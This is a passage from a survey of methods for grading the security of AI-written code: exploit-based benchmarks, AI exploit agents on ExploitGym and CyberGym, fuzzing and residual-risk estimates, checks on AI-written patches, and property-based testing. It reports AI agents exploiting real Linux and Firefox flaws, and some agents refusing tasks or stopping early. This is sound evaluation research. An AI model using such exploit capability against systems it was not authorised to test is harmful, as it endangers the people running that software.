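For some BaxBench attacks, the grader also opens the application's database afterward and looks for secrets stored without adequate protection. The prompt tells the model where to put the database. To an outside user, an application that stores passwords as plain text behaves just like one that protects them. The difference matters only if an attacker has obtained the database, so this test assumes a more powerful attacker than the others do.

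Chen and colleagues consider executable tests insufficient for weak cryptography, hard-coded passwords and information leaks, so SecCodeBench-V2 has an odd number of language models read the code and vote. Only a handful of the 98 tasks involve these flaws, but they are graded without observing any effect. For the other flaws, SecCodeBench-V2 first runs functional tests, gives the model that wrote the code up to three chances to repair a failure, and then attacks only the code that works.

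Exploit-based grading also depends on static analysis, despite the contrast between them. Vero and colleagues extended an initial list of suspected attacks by examining sample programs written by people and by GPT-4o, both by hand and with a commercial analyzer. The analyzer could flag weaknesses that nobody had yet thought to attack.

### Effects, error messages and calls to helper functions

SusVibes takes its attacks from the tests that developers added when they fixed a flaw. Each task has an average of 3.5 security tests and 67 functional tests. Zhao and colleagues ran the tests on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both.

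This procedure confirms that the tests separate two particular programs, but not that they would accept a third program that is secure in a different way. Developers write such tests to protect their own fix and can reasonably check its details, such as the wording of an error message or a call to a certain internal function.

Suppose the developers of the archive program made it stop with the message "unsafe path", and their test checks for that message. The test would fail an unpacker that skips the hostile entry and extracts the rest, even though it never writes outside its folder, and would pass one that writes the hostile file before displaying the message. The grader would have to check the disk for files written outside the folder to test for the effect.

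When an exploit's effect is hard to measure, a test may check a substitute. In one SusVibes task, the model writes the function that verifies passwords in Django, a web framework. A secure version does similar work whether or not an account has a usable password, because a difference in response time would help an attacker discover which usernames exist. Response times vary for many reasons, so a test that measures them can be unreliable. The paper illustrates this task with a test called `test_make_password_calls`, whose name suggests that it checks for calls to a password function instead. Such a test gives the same result every time, but in its original form it could reject code that equalised the response time by other means.

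Zhao and colleagues had five software engineers review the tests for 200 candidate tasks. The engineers found that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the developers' implementation. Another 44% tested the right property but might not accommodate some secure alternatives, and 49.5% covered the alternatives fully. The engineers then revised the problematic tests, which left 186 tasks. Before the revision, about half the tests could have rejected a secure program, although professional developers had written them and they had passed the three-version check. Benchmarks that collect tests from past fixes without a similar review may make models' code look less secure than it is.

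### Attacks that a language model writes

An expert takes about three hours to build a BaxBench scenario. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do most of this work for less than $4 per scenario, leaving a person about 15 minutes of checking.

GPT-5 first describes a new web application, and four models write sample programs for it. GPT-5 then writes functional tests, lists the flaws that such an application might have, and drafts an attack for each. If an attack fails, the program may be secure or the attack may be broken. The system tries to tell these apart with a pair of programs:

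1. It runs the attack on a sample program. GPT-5 reads the code and the record of the run, and judges whether the verdict is right.
2. GPT-5 creates the opposite version by repairing a vulnerable program or putting the flaw into a secure one. It works from a description of the flaw in words and does not see the attack's code.
3. The system accepts the attack only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the secure one. If the change breaks a functional test, the system discards the changed program and tries another sample.

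Hiding the attack's code matters because GPT-5 could otherwise block only that attack, leaving the flaw in place. To check for flaws such as path traversal, the system plants a random string somewhere on the server that the application should not expose. The attack succeeds only if it returns that string, so an error message or an unusual response is not enough.

The researchers ran the system on BaxBench's own 28 scenarios and compared its verdicts with those of the expert-written tests. The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the programs. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the original benchmark, including two faulty tests. The generated attacks marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the experts' attacks did. Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the generated attacks missed 164 that the experts' attacks caught, mostly because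 they did not check for plaintext passwords.

A grader can flag more programs just by raising false alarms, so the comparison alone doesn't show which set of attacks is better. Von Arx and colleagues therefore inspected all 71 generated attacks and found one unsound. In 11 of the 28 scenarios, the generated attacks tested for the same flaw as the experts' attacks but more thoroughly, and in six they covered additional weakness classes. For three applications that handle files, the experts had tested only for path traversal, while the generated attacks also tested for command injection. Most of the extra flags are therefore probably correct, so the expert-written attacks had missed many vulnerable programs.

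The audit is limited because the researchers were checking their own system, and in a further review people often disagreed about whether a set of attacks was thorough enough. Attacks that exhaust a server's resources were often spurious in both benchmarks, so the main results leave out that weakness class, and the count of one unsound attack presumably doesn't cover it. These attacks can have a real effect, but a grader can't tell a vulnerability from an ordinary limit because the application's description didn't specify how much traffic or data the program had to handle.

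Vero and colleagues write that the exploits in BaxBench provide a "sound upper bound" on security. If every successful attack reveals a real flaw, the share of programs that survive is at least as large as the share that are secure. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, such a grader is complete, because it accepts every secure program, but it may not be sound, since it may also accept insecure ones.

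Vero and colleagues concede that a static analyzer can consider every path through a program, while an attack may miss some. They consider this less important in their setting because they derive the attacks from the application's description and aim them at flaws that would matter in use. The generated attacks weaken that argument because they came from the same descriptions and aimed at the same kinds of flaw, yet flagged more than twice as many programs. The share of programs that survive a set of attacks is an upper bound on the share that are secure, but it can be far too high.

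### What a stronger attacker changes

Language models can now produce attacks on real software, which affects how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides. *CyberGym* (2025) tests an early step in producing an attack. An agent, a model that can run tools and act over many steps, receives a program's code and a written description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark covers 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The best agents triggered about 20% of them when it appeared, and by May 2026 leading models performed strongly on many benchmarks of this kind.

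The work on CyberGym also uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete official fixes. A grader that uses the developers' fix as its example of secure code may therefore be relying on a fix that stops the recorded attack but leaves the flaw open to another.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs code without permission. It proves success by retrieving a secret it could not otherwise reach. A second agent then checks that the attack used the intended flaw. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome.

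With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. With the defences on, those successes fell to 45 and 21. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* reported that score for a newer specialised model. Mythos Preview scored 17.5%, although the test conditions may have differed.

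Agents also succeed outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single automated run that validated 948 Linux flaws that could give a local user greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that for six Firefox releases, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release.

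Exploit-based graders usually require much less than ExploitGym. CASE-Bench requires only a sanitizer report, even if nobody knows how to take over the program through the reported error. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the ordinary programs without sanitizers, because a sanitizer stops the program at the first memory error, before the attack can finish. They acknowledge that some flaws in their benchmark may be impossible to exploit. "Correct but exploitable" can therefore be too strong a label for code that merely misuses memory.

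A serious flaw can produce a harmless-looking result. In one ExploitGym task, the starting input crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced only an ordinary error in the normal version. A grader that replayed this input on the normal version would have reported no effect, but GPT-5.4 used the same flaw to run code. The attack worked with several of the browser's usual defences off and failed with them on.

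Code that passes a fixed proof-of-concept attack today will pass the same attack next year. But as attackers improve, that pass becomes a less reliable sign that the code will resist them. Even modest changes to an attack can change the result. On 40 CASE-Bench tasks, Yu and colleagues tried three variants of each attack, and 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original failed against at least one variant.

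A benchmark could use an agent that adapts its attack to each program, but a result of "no exploit found" would then depend on the agent and its budget. In six-hour runs on ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. Agents also succeed on different tasks. Only Mythos Preview solved 56 of the tasks, and only GPT-5.5 solved another 26, so one agent's failure is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

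An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. OpenAI's standard safety filters, when turned on, blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases. A grader that counted these runs as failed attacks would treat the agent's limits as evidence that the program is safe.

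The agents in ExploitGym also exploited flaws other than the intended ones. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, but used a different flaw from the intended one in 69 of them. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases because they want to compare agents on the same flaws, but the cases matter just as much as the others for judging whether a program is safe. A benchmark that replays one attack for one known flaw cannot detect these other flaws.

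### Whether an exploit test measures the code itself

Patir and colleagues argue that a static label is a property of the checker, while a passed exploit test is a property of the code. Their data allow a partial test of this claim because they judged working programs from CWEval and BaxBench in two ways. One verdict came from the benchmarks' attacks. The other came from two language models, which determined which secure-coding practices would be enough to stop each attack and then judged whether the program followed them. GPT-5-nano, one of the two models, also settled their disagreements. This second verdict resembles a static label because it comes from reading the code.

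In 287 cases the program appeared to follow the right practices, but the attack succeeded. Patir and colleagues call these *compliant but vulnerable*. In one example, a program puts a user's text into a web response header, where a line break can let an attacker add more headers. The program checks only that the text is validly encoded, and text containing line breaks can pass that check. The judges credited the program with validating its input because the practice as written doesn't specify which property to check.

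Cases like this support the claim, because no amount of good practice elsewhere in the code changes what the attack achieved.

The opposite mismatch, *secure by other means*, was much more common. In 1,100 cases, the attack failed although the judges did not find a sufficient set of the expected practices. In one case, similar to the archive program, a coding agent worked out each file's final location and confirmed that it was inside the destination folder. The judges marked the code as non-compliant because they were looking for a list of permitted names or a particular way of simplifying the path. The defence was sensible, and a grader that relied on the list of practices would have been wrong to fail it.

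But a failed attack does not show that a program is "secure by other means", because a program with no defence would land in the same group if the attack missed its flaw. Patir and colleagues attribute the group to defences outside their list, such as protections built into web frameworks. This probably explains many of the 1,100 cases, but some of the programs are probably vulnerable. Patir and colleagues used BaxBench's original attacks, and the generated attacks of von Arx and colleagues flagged more than twice as many programs on the same scenarios. That ratio cannot be applied to the 1,100 cases, because the two studies graded different programs. Finding out how many are vulnerable would require further attacks or a careful reading of a sample.

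Patir and colleagues acknowledge that executable tests may miss flaws they do not cover. Their claim therefore fits programs that fail an exploit test better than programs that pass. A pass depends on which attacks are tried, much as a clean scan depends on the analyzer's rules. If the maintainers of BaxBench add an attack, a program's grade can change from secure to insecure even though its code stays the same.

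## Fuzzing, which pairs generated inputs with a crash detector

A fuzzer generates its own inputs, often thousands per second, and can find a flaw that nobody suspected, whereas an exploit-based grader tries only the attacks that someone has written for it. The fuzzer needs a separate oracle to judge each run. In ordinary fuzzing, this oracle rejects a run if the program crashes, hangs or triggers a sanitizer report. It is an implicit oracle in the classification by Barr and colleagues, so it needs no description of the program's purpose.

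The same crash detector works for an image library and a network tool. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts its false-positive rate near zero, which is plausible because a crash comes with an input that reproduces it.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

A *blackbox* fuzzer ignores what happens inside the program. Most current fuzzers are *greybox*, or coverage-guided, meaning that they record which code each input executes and use that record to choose what to try next. For the archive program, a campaign would go as follows:

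1. A developer writes a *harness*, a short program that passes each input to the unpacker, and supplies a few ordinary archives as *seeds*.
2. The compiler adds instructions to the unpacker that record which branches of the code each run takes.
3. The fuzzer picks an archive from its collection and changes it, for instance by flipping bits, deleting bytes or splicing in part of another archive.
4. It runs the unpacker on the result.
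5. If the run crashes, exceeds a time limit or triggers a sanitizer, the fuzzer saves the archive as a finding.
6. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, the fuzzer adds the archive to its collection. Otherwise it discards the archive.
7. It returns to step 3 until the time is up.

Keeping the inputs that reach new code lets the fuzzer build a complicated archive in stages, although random changes would almost never produce one in a single step. The method does worse when an input has to be exactly right before it reaches new code. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025, in which automated systems found and patched flaws in C and Java programs. In that competition, compressed data, text encodings and pattern checks kept a standard fuzzer from reaching flaws.

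A bug that is easy to trigger can also keep a fuzzer from reaching harder ones. One harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, contained four flaws that made the program time out and two that exhausted its memory. After the fuzzer found one of the time-outs, it kept triggering the same one and did not reach two of the other flaws.

### What the detector can see

Many memory errors do not crash a program. If a C program writes one byte past the end of a block of memory, it may just change a neighbouring value and keep running. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, detects such errors by leaving forbidden gaps around blocks of memory, keeping a map of the bytes that the program may use, and checking the map at each read and write. It also marks a block as forbidden when the program releases it. At the first forbidden access, it stops the program and prints the *crash stack*, the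 chain of function calls in progress.

AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes outside a block of memory, use of memory after it has been freed, and attempts to free the same block twice. It can miss an overflow from one field of a record into the next, because both fields are in the same block. It can also miss an access so far out of range that it lands in a different valid block.

Other errors need other sanitizers. One flaw in the DARPA competition was a signed integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, where the result of a calculation was too large for its type. AddressSanitizer does not check for this, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does. Several teams had included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but only one handled the flaw correctly. Another flaw, in the Linux component systemd, caused a crash only on the second execution. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, and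 systems that ran each input only once discarded valid findings.

None of these tools monitors where a program writes on the disk, so a plain fuzzer passes the vulnerable archive program. Running the fuzzer longer would not help, because it may already have generated a hostile archive whose effect the oracle did not detect.

| Weakness | What happens during the run | What detects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
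| Access outside a memory block, or after its release | Sometimes a crash | AddressSanitizer |
| Signed integer overflow | Often nothing visible | UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer |
| Endless loop | The run does not finish | A time limit |
| Path traversal | A normal file operation | An added check on file locations |
| Missing permission check | A normal response | A rule about who may do what |
| Plaintext passwords | A normal database entry | An inspection of the database |

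Testers can add such checks to a fuzzer. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, has detectors for several kinds of injection, and the flaws in the competition included path traversal and command injection. But someone has to write a detector for each class of flaw, and the archive program's check is already a small statement of what it must not do.

However good the detector, the fuzzer must still generate an input that reaches the flaw. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the competition's 63 planted vulnerabilities, three times, for up to six hours per harness on 16 processor cores. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. They attribute the gap to the more structured inputs that Java programs expect, poorer seeds, and the many Java flaws that involve time-outs or memory exhaustion. The C result also overstates the fuzzer's ability, because the organisers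 had made many of the C flaws easy to find in order to test patching.

Fuzzing works best on C and C++ code that parses files or network messages. It reveals much less about the Python functions and web applications that make up most benchmarks of AI-written code, because their languages prevent most memory errors and their important flaws don't crash the program.

### What a silent campaign proves

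Suppose a fuzzer runs a program *n* times and nothing crashes. If every run is an independent draw from the same distribution of inputs, and each has probability *p* of crashing, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Ruling out the values of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a program runs n times without crashing, its crash probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, that bound is about 0.3%. Ten minutes at 1,000 runs per second gives 600,000 runs and, if none crashes, a bound of five in a million. A full day without a crash lowers the bound to about 3.5 in 100 million.

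Here, *p* is the chance that this fuzzer's next input crashes the program, not the chance that the program has a flaw or that an attacker will find one. Suppose a crash requires one exact four-byte value, and the fuzzer picks those bytes at random. Each run then has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash, so at 1,000 runs per second the fuzzer would need about 149 days for a 95% chance of a crash. An attacker who has read the code can supply the value on the first attempt. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that a campaign without a crash, however long, gives no confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities.

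Böhme proposes the more modest goal of estimating the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input would reveal a bug when none has so far. The method comes from ecology. Ecologists who sample insects in a rain forest never see every species, but they can use the number of species seen only once to estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, an input corresponds to an insect, and a species can be a branch of the code, a path through it or a bug.

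The first bug would be a new species, so the residual risk cannot exceed the probability that the next input discovers any new species (the *discovery probability*). That in turn cannot exceed the expected number of new species per input. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing helped to develop, estimates this last quantity as

(number of species seen exactly once) ÷ (number of runs)

If 20 branches were each reached by only one of a million runs, the estimate is 20 in a million. A client could ask for a bound of, say, one in 100 million, and a tester could estimate how many more inputs that would take.

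The Good–Turing estimator can fail because branches are not independent. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which 99 runs leave four branches seen once, for an estimate of 0.04. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used part of the program and raises the count to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the *runs* that contain at least one branch seen once. The hundredth run raises that count from two to three, and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was about a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's.

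These estimators assume that the distribution of inputs stays fixed, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its inputs in response to earlier runs. Böhme's first experiments, with six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, suggested that the estimators still worked reasonably well. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns, because the chance of finding a particular error grows as the campaign goes on. A tester who relied on those estimators might stop far too early. Böhme and his colleagues proposed new ones that correct for the underestimate.

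The estimates also depend on what the fuzzer counts. If it counts only branches, they reveal little about a flaw in code that it has run many times but never with the value that causes a crash. No estimate covers violations that the detector would miss.

More computing power lowers the risk of missing bugs only slowly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, showed that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same known bugs, but finding each additional bug within 24 hours may require doubling the number of machines again. At that rate, finding five more bugs would take 32 times as many machines. A benchmark that extends its fuzzing campaign from one hour to two probably gains little assurance, and an attacker with a much larger budget may still find bugs it missed.

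### How fuzzing evaluations mislead

Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers on fuzzing in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) and found problems in every evaluation. Fuzzers change inputs at random, so results can vary greatly between runs, yet most papers either did not repeat their experiments or did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Results also depended on the seed inputs and on how long the fuzzer ran, and a fuzzer that led after a few hours could be behind after a day. The researchers recommended repeated trials of at least 24 hours and tests on programs with known bugs.

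They also objected to counting crashes instead of bugs. Fuzzers usually group crashing inputs by the code they execute, and many papers reported the number of groups as the number of bugs. In one experiment on cxxfilt, a small tool for decoding names in C++ programs, nine patches fixed the crashes from all 57,142 inputs that the fuzzer had classified as unique.

Grouping can also merge separate bugs into one. In the DARPA competition, one large function of shadowsocks, a networking program, contained five separate overflows that differed only by line number. Several systems treated them as one bug.

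A grader that returns only a pass or a fail avoids the counting problem, but not the other problems. The same program may pass one fuzzing campaign and fail the next. A reader therefore needs to know the seeds, running time, number of repetitions and enabled sanitizers to interpret a pass.

### AI-written patches under closer checks

The most useful evidence on AI-written code concerns patches for C and C++ programs, partly because many of these programs already have fuzzing harnesses. A model receives a vulnerable program, an input that crashes it and usually the crash report, and has to fix the flaw. The simplest grader rebuilds the patched program and reruns the same input. Several studies have measured how many patches pass this check but fail a stricter one.

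Meta (2025) introduced AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found. Meta's engineers tested several models on the 113 simpler ones, where the cause of the crash lay within a single function. The models could keep trying until the program built and the known crash stopped. They succeeded on about 60% of the tasks. The engineers then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of a correctly repaired program, a form of differential testing. Only 5–11% of the tasks had a patch that passed all of these checks.

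Security experts also reviewed 44 patches by one model, Llama 4 Maverick, that had survived the ten minutes of fuzzing, and accepted five. Surviving further fuzzing was therefore weak evidence of a correct fix. The stricter test, comparison with the repaired program, passed all five but also seven that the experts rejected. The success rate is a poor guide to current agents, because the models are now old and Meta's patching tool could change only functions on the crash stack. The sample is still a useful warning that these tests can pass bad patches.

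DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge awarded up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that proved a flaw. Late submissions earned as little as half of those points. The organisers ran each patch against the crashing inputs of all seven finalist teams. According to *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), the organisers also validated patches by hand after the competition.

Teams lost points on a challenge if many of their submissions were wrong, but only 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. This still decided second place, as Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties and finished 8.7 points behind.

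The winner, Team Atlanta, had a patch accuracy of 83.8%, and Trail of Bits had 79.2%. Shellphish, which fuzzed its patched programs for five minutes before submitting them, reached 100%, although Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched explain part of this. Theori and Fuzzing Brain reached only 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because of bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges.

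Zhang and colleagues then gave the 63 vulnerabilities to two simpler agents, the coding agent Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The automatic checks included the project's functional tests as well as the known crash. Experts rejected 20 of the 53 passing patches from Claude Code and 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval.

One rejected patch resembles the archive example. It was supposed to stop path traversal through symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The patch rewrote relative links as absolute ones during extraction, when it should only have checked where they led.

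Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the experiment with ten newer combinations of agent and model, from February 2026. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. But when the team reviewed all 630 results by hand, it found 145 incorrect patches that had passed every automatic check.

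Not every wrong patch is unsafe. The most common problem, with 55 cases, was a change in the program's normal behavior. In 38 cases the patch suppressed the crash without removing its cause, and in 28 its check was too weak or incomplete. A patch could fall into more than one group.

*PatchBench*, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), separates security from correct behaviour more clearly. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects, each with a flaw whose proper fix lies outside the functions on the crash stack. To find other inputs that trigger the same flaw, the researchers used *directed* fuzzing, which starts from the known crashing input and stays close to the path it takes through the program. In ten minutes, this produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing. Meta had used only ordinary fuzzing, which may partly explain why so many bad patches went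 undetected.

Across 11 agents, patches stopped the known crash on 83.1% of the tasks. They stopped all the related crashes on about 66%, so roughly one in five of the patches that stopped the known crash still let a variant of the same input crash the program. Only 45.3% also preserved the program's normal behaviour, which the researchers checked by running functional tests and comparing outputs with a correctly patched version. For the strongest combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding agent Codex, the three figures were 97.2%, 81.7% and 59.2%.

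A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how a patch can stop a crash without fixing its cause. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list, but in one situation it did not. Another part of the program treated the first argument as that list and read memory outside the permitted area. An agent added a check where the crash occurred to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the known crash, but a similar operation elsewhere still read outside its memory. If the first argument was itself a list, the program used the wrong data and kept running, so a crash detector could not catch the error.

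| Study | Basic checks | Closer checks | Passing patches later rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Build, known crash | Fuzzing, comparison with a correct fix | More than 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Build, known crash, functional tests | Human review | 38% and 46% |
| Team Atlanta | Build, known crash, functional tests | Human review | About 20–40% |
| Shen and colleagues | Known crash | Related crashes, functional tests, comparison with a correct fix | 45% on average |

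The studies differ in models, tasks and checks, so the table does not show a trend over time. Shen and colleagues chose flaws that are hard to trace. They also argue that Meta's comparison of internal states can reject a good patch, because equivalent programs may reach the same result in different ways. In Meta's small sample, though, the comparison rejected none of the patches that the experts accepted.

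Directed fuzzing, functional tests and output comparison together still missed some bad patches. Shen and colleagues reviewed the patches that passed all their checks and found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Team Atlanta's system left part of the underlying flaw in place.

OSS-Fuzz began sending AI-written patches to C and C++ projects in July 2026. According to Kilian and Ingram, the service checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. The wrong patches in Team Atlanta's study had passed much the same checks. For now, Google engineers also review every proposed patch.

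## Property-based tests, which state rules for every input

A property-based test generates its own inputs, as a fuzzer does, but it checks each run against a rule that someone wrote for the program. It can therefore catch a misplaced file even when the program doesn't crash. In the classification by Barr and colleagues, such a rule is usually a specified oracle.

### From a rule to a counterexample

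Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, described the tool that made the method popular, a small library for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a *property*, a statement that should hold for every input, as a function that returns true or false. One of their examples concerns a function that reverses lists. Reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining the results in the opposite order:

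reverse(xs ++ ys) = reverse(ys) ++ reverse(xs)

A *generator* supplies random lists for xs and ys, small ones first and larger ones later. QuickCheck evaluates the property on 100 cases and reports success if it holds each time. The programmer never has to work out the reverse of any particular list. If a case fails, QuickCheck stops and prints it as a *counterexample*. For a wrong version of the rule, with xs and ys in their original order on the right-hand side, QuickCheck found the counterexample [2] and [−2, 1] on the first try.

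Random counterexamples can be large and full of irrelevant detail. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck to look for smaller ones, a step now called *shrinking*. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues, 2014) explains that the tool tries smaller variants of the failing input, moves to the first one that also fails, and repeats this until no smaller variant fails. If an archive of 40 files makes the unpacker break its rule, shrinking might reduce it to a single file with a hostile name. Shrinking doesn't change a grader's verdict, but it helps a person check whether the failure is a real flaw.

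### What the archive test needs

The property for the archive program is that unpacking any archive into any destination folder leaves everything outside that folder unchanged. To check this, the test records the surrounding files before the run and compares them afterwards, which catches new, overwritten and deleted files.

The input generator determines whether the test can catch a violation. Random bytes almost never form a valid archive, so the unpacker rejects them and the property holds. Valid archives whose file names are random letters don't catch violations either, because those names all lead into the folder. A useful generator builds valid archives and often includes entries that lead outside the folder, by each route the format allows, including symbolic links. It also mixes these entries with ordinary files, so the test can catch an unpacker that mishandles only some combinations.

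A property is *vacuous* in a test if it passes only because the test never tries an input that could make it fail. Claessen and Hughes came close to this with a function that inserts an item into a sorted list. They generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones, which left mostly short lists because a longer random list is less likely to be sorted. The function passed all 100 tests, but a faulty function could easily work on lists that short. In one run 43% of the lists were empty, and in another only 19 of the 100 had more than one element.

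Claessen and Hughes had more trouble with a program that makes two logical expressions match by filling in their variables. Every property passed, but in over 95% of the relevant cases one of the expressions was a single variable, which makes the task trivial. A generator written for the problem reduced the trivial cases to 20–25%. They call the earlier result "a false sense of security" and recommend checking the distribution of test cases. Benchmarks that use property tests could publish that distribution. Even with a good generator, 100 passes are modest evidence, because by the rule of three the next generated archive could still have a 3% chance of breaking the property.

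### Judging outputs without knowing the right one

A *metamorphic relation* lets a tester check several runs of a program against each other. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines, which can be tested with the rule sin(x) = sin(π − x). The tester starts with a *source* input such as 12, transforms it into a *follow-up* input, π − 12, runs the program on both, and checks that the outputs are equal. The relation can also be an inequality, such as the rule that adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results.

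*Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to access control. The paper's tool explores a website as two users, A and B, and records which pages the site offers to each. It then requests, as user B, a page offered only to user A. If B receives the same response as A, the tool reports a vulnerability. Nobody has to write down which user may see which page, because the tool infers this from the links the site displays.

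The researchers wrote 76 such relations and tried them on Jenkins, which automates software builds, and Joomla, which manages website content. The relations detected 85% of the vulnerabilities they targeted, and at most 0.19% of the follow-up inputs caused a false alarm. A developer would probably accept that rate, but it could be too high for a grader that fails a program after any alarm, since a thousand follow-up inputs would produce about two false alarms at 0.19%. The site's links also don't always reflect its access rules, since a public page may appear only in A's menu.

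*Differential testing* runs the same input through several programs that do the same job and looks for disagreements. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck to compare a complicated method for checking logical formulas with a simpler one, and found three bugs. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues used differential testing on the software that checks the digital certificates browsers rely on to confirm that they have reached the real website.

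As with archives, random text almost never forms a readable certificate. The researchers took apart 243,246 real certificates and recombined the pieces into more than 8 million synthetic ones. Programs could read these, but they often broke the rules for a valid certificate. The researchers found 208 kinds of disagreement among the programs and traced them to 15 causes. One library, MatrixSSL, accepted an outdated type of certificate in a way that let its holder impersonate any website. None of the real certificates exposed a related bug in another library, GnuTLS, so tests with ordinary inputs would have missed it.

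A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, and sometimes neither is. Brubaker and colleagues found harmless disagreements where the standard leaves a choice to the programmer. In *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (2025), You, Chen and colleagues compared 50 programs that read ZIP archives, and almost every pair interpreted some archives differently. Some of these differences are dangerous. For example, a mail filter may examine one version of an archive's contents while the recipient's program opens another. But a grader that failed any unpacker that disagreed with a reference program would fail nearly all of them, mostly for reasons unrelated to where they write files.

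Agreement does not prove safety either, because both programs can have the same mistake. If the generated unpacker and the reference both use the file names in the archive without checking them, they will write the same file to the same wrong place.

### Requirements about one run and about two

The archive rule concerns a single run, so one stray file is enough to show a violation. Many security requirements have this form. For example, a program must never run a command supplied by a user or return a planted secret. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) gives the example of requiring that database commands built from user input contain no unescaped special characters.

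Testing that one user's secret never affects what another user sees requires comparing two runs. Suppose a web page shows Bob the number 17. That run alone doesn't show whether the number depends on Alice's secret, so the tester has to change the secret, keep everything else the same, and see whether Bob's page changes.

This requirement is called *noninterference*. Hriţcu and colleagues define it over pairs of runs. Write S₁ ≈ S₂ if two states of a system look the same to an observer who cannot see secrets. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every pair of starting states:

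if S₁ ≈ S₂, and the runs from S₁ and S₂ finish in S₁′ and S₂′, then S₁′ ≈ S₂′

Two starting states generated independently will almost never satisfy S₁ ≈ S₂, because all their public parts have to match, so the test would discard nearly every pair. Hriţcu and colleagues therefore generate one state at random and make the second by changing only the secrets.

Both runs also have to finish, and they have to do enough for a secret to leak. The researchers tested a simple simulated computer that labels every number as secret or public. They planted six bugs in its rules, one at a time, and gave each method of generating programs up to five minutes per bug. The last column of the table shows the average time to find one of these bugs, which labelled the sum of two numbers public even if one of them was secret.

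| How the generator chose instructions | Tests per second | Tests discarded | Bugs found | Time to find the addition bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly at random | 24,129 | 79% | 4 of 6 | 83 seconds |
| Favouring instructions that avoid early stops | 11,466 | 62% | 4 of 6 | 5 seconds |
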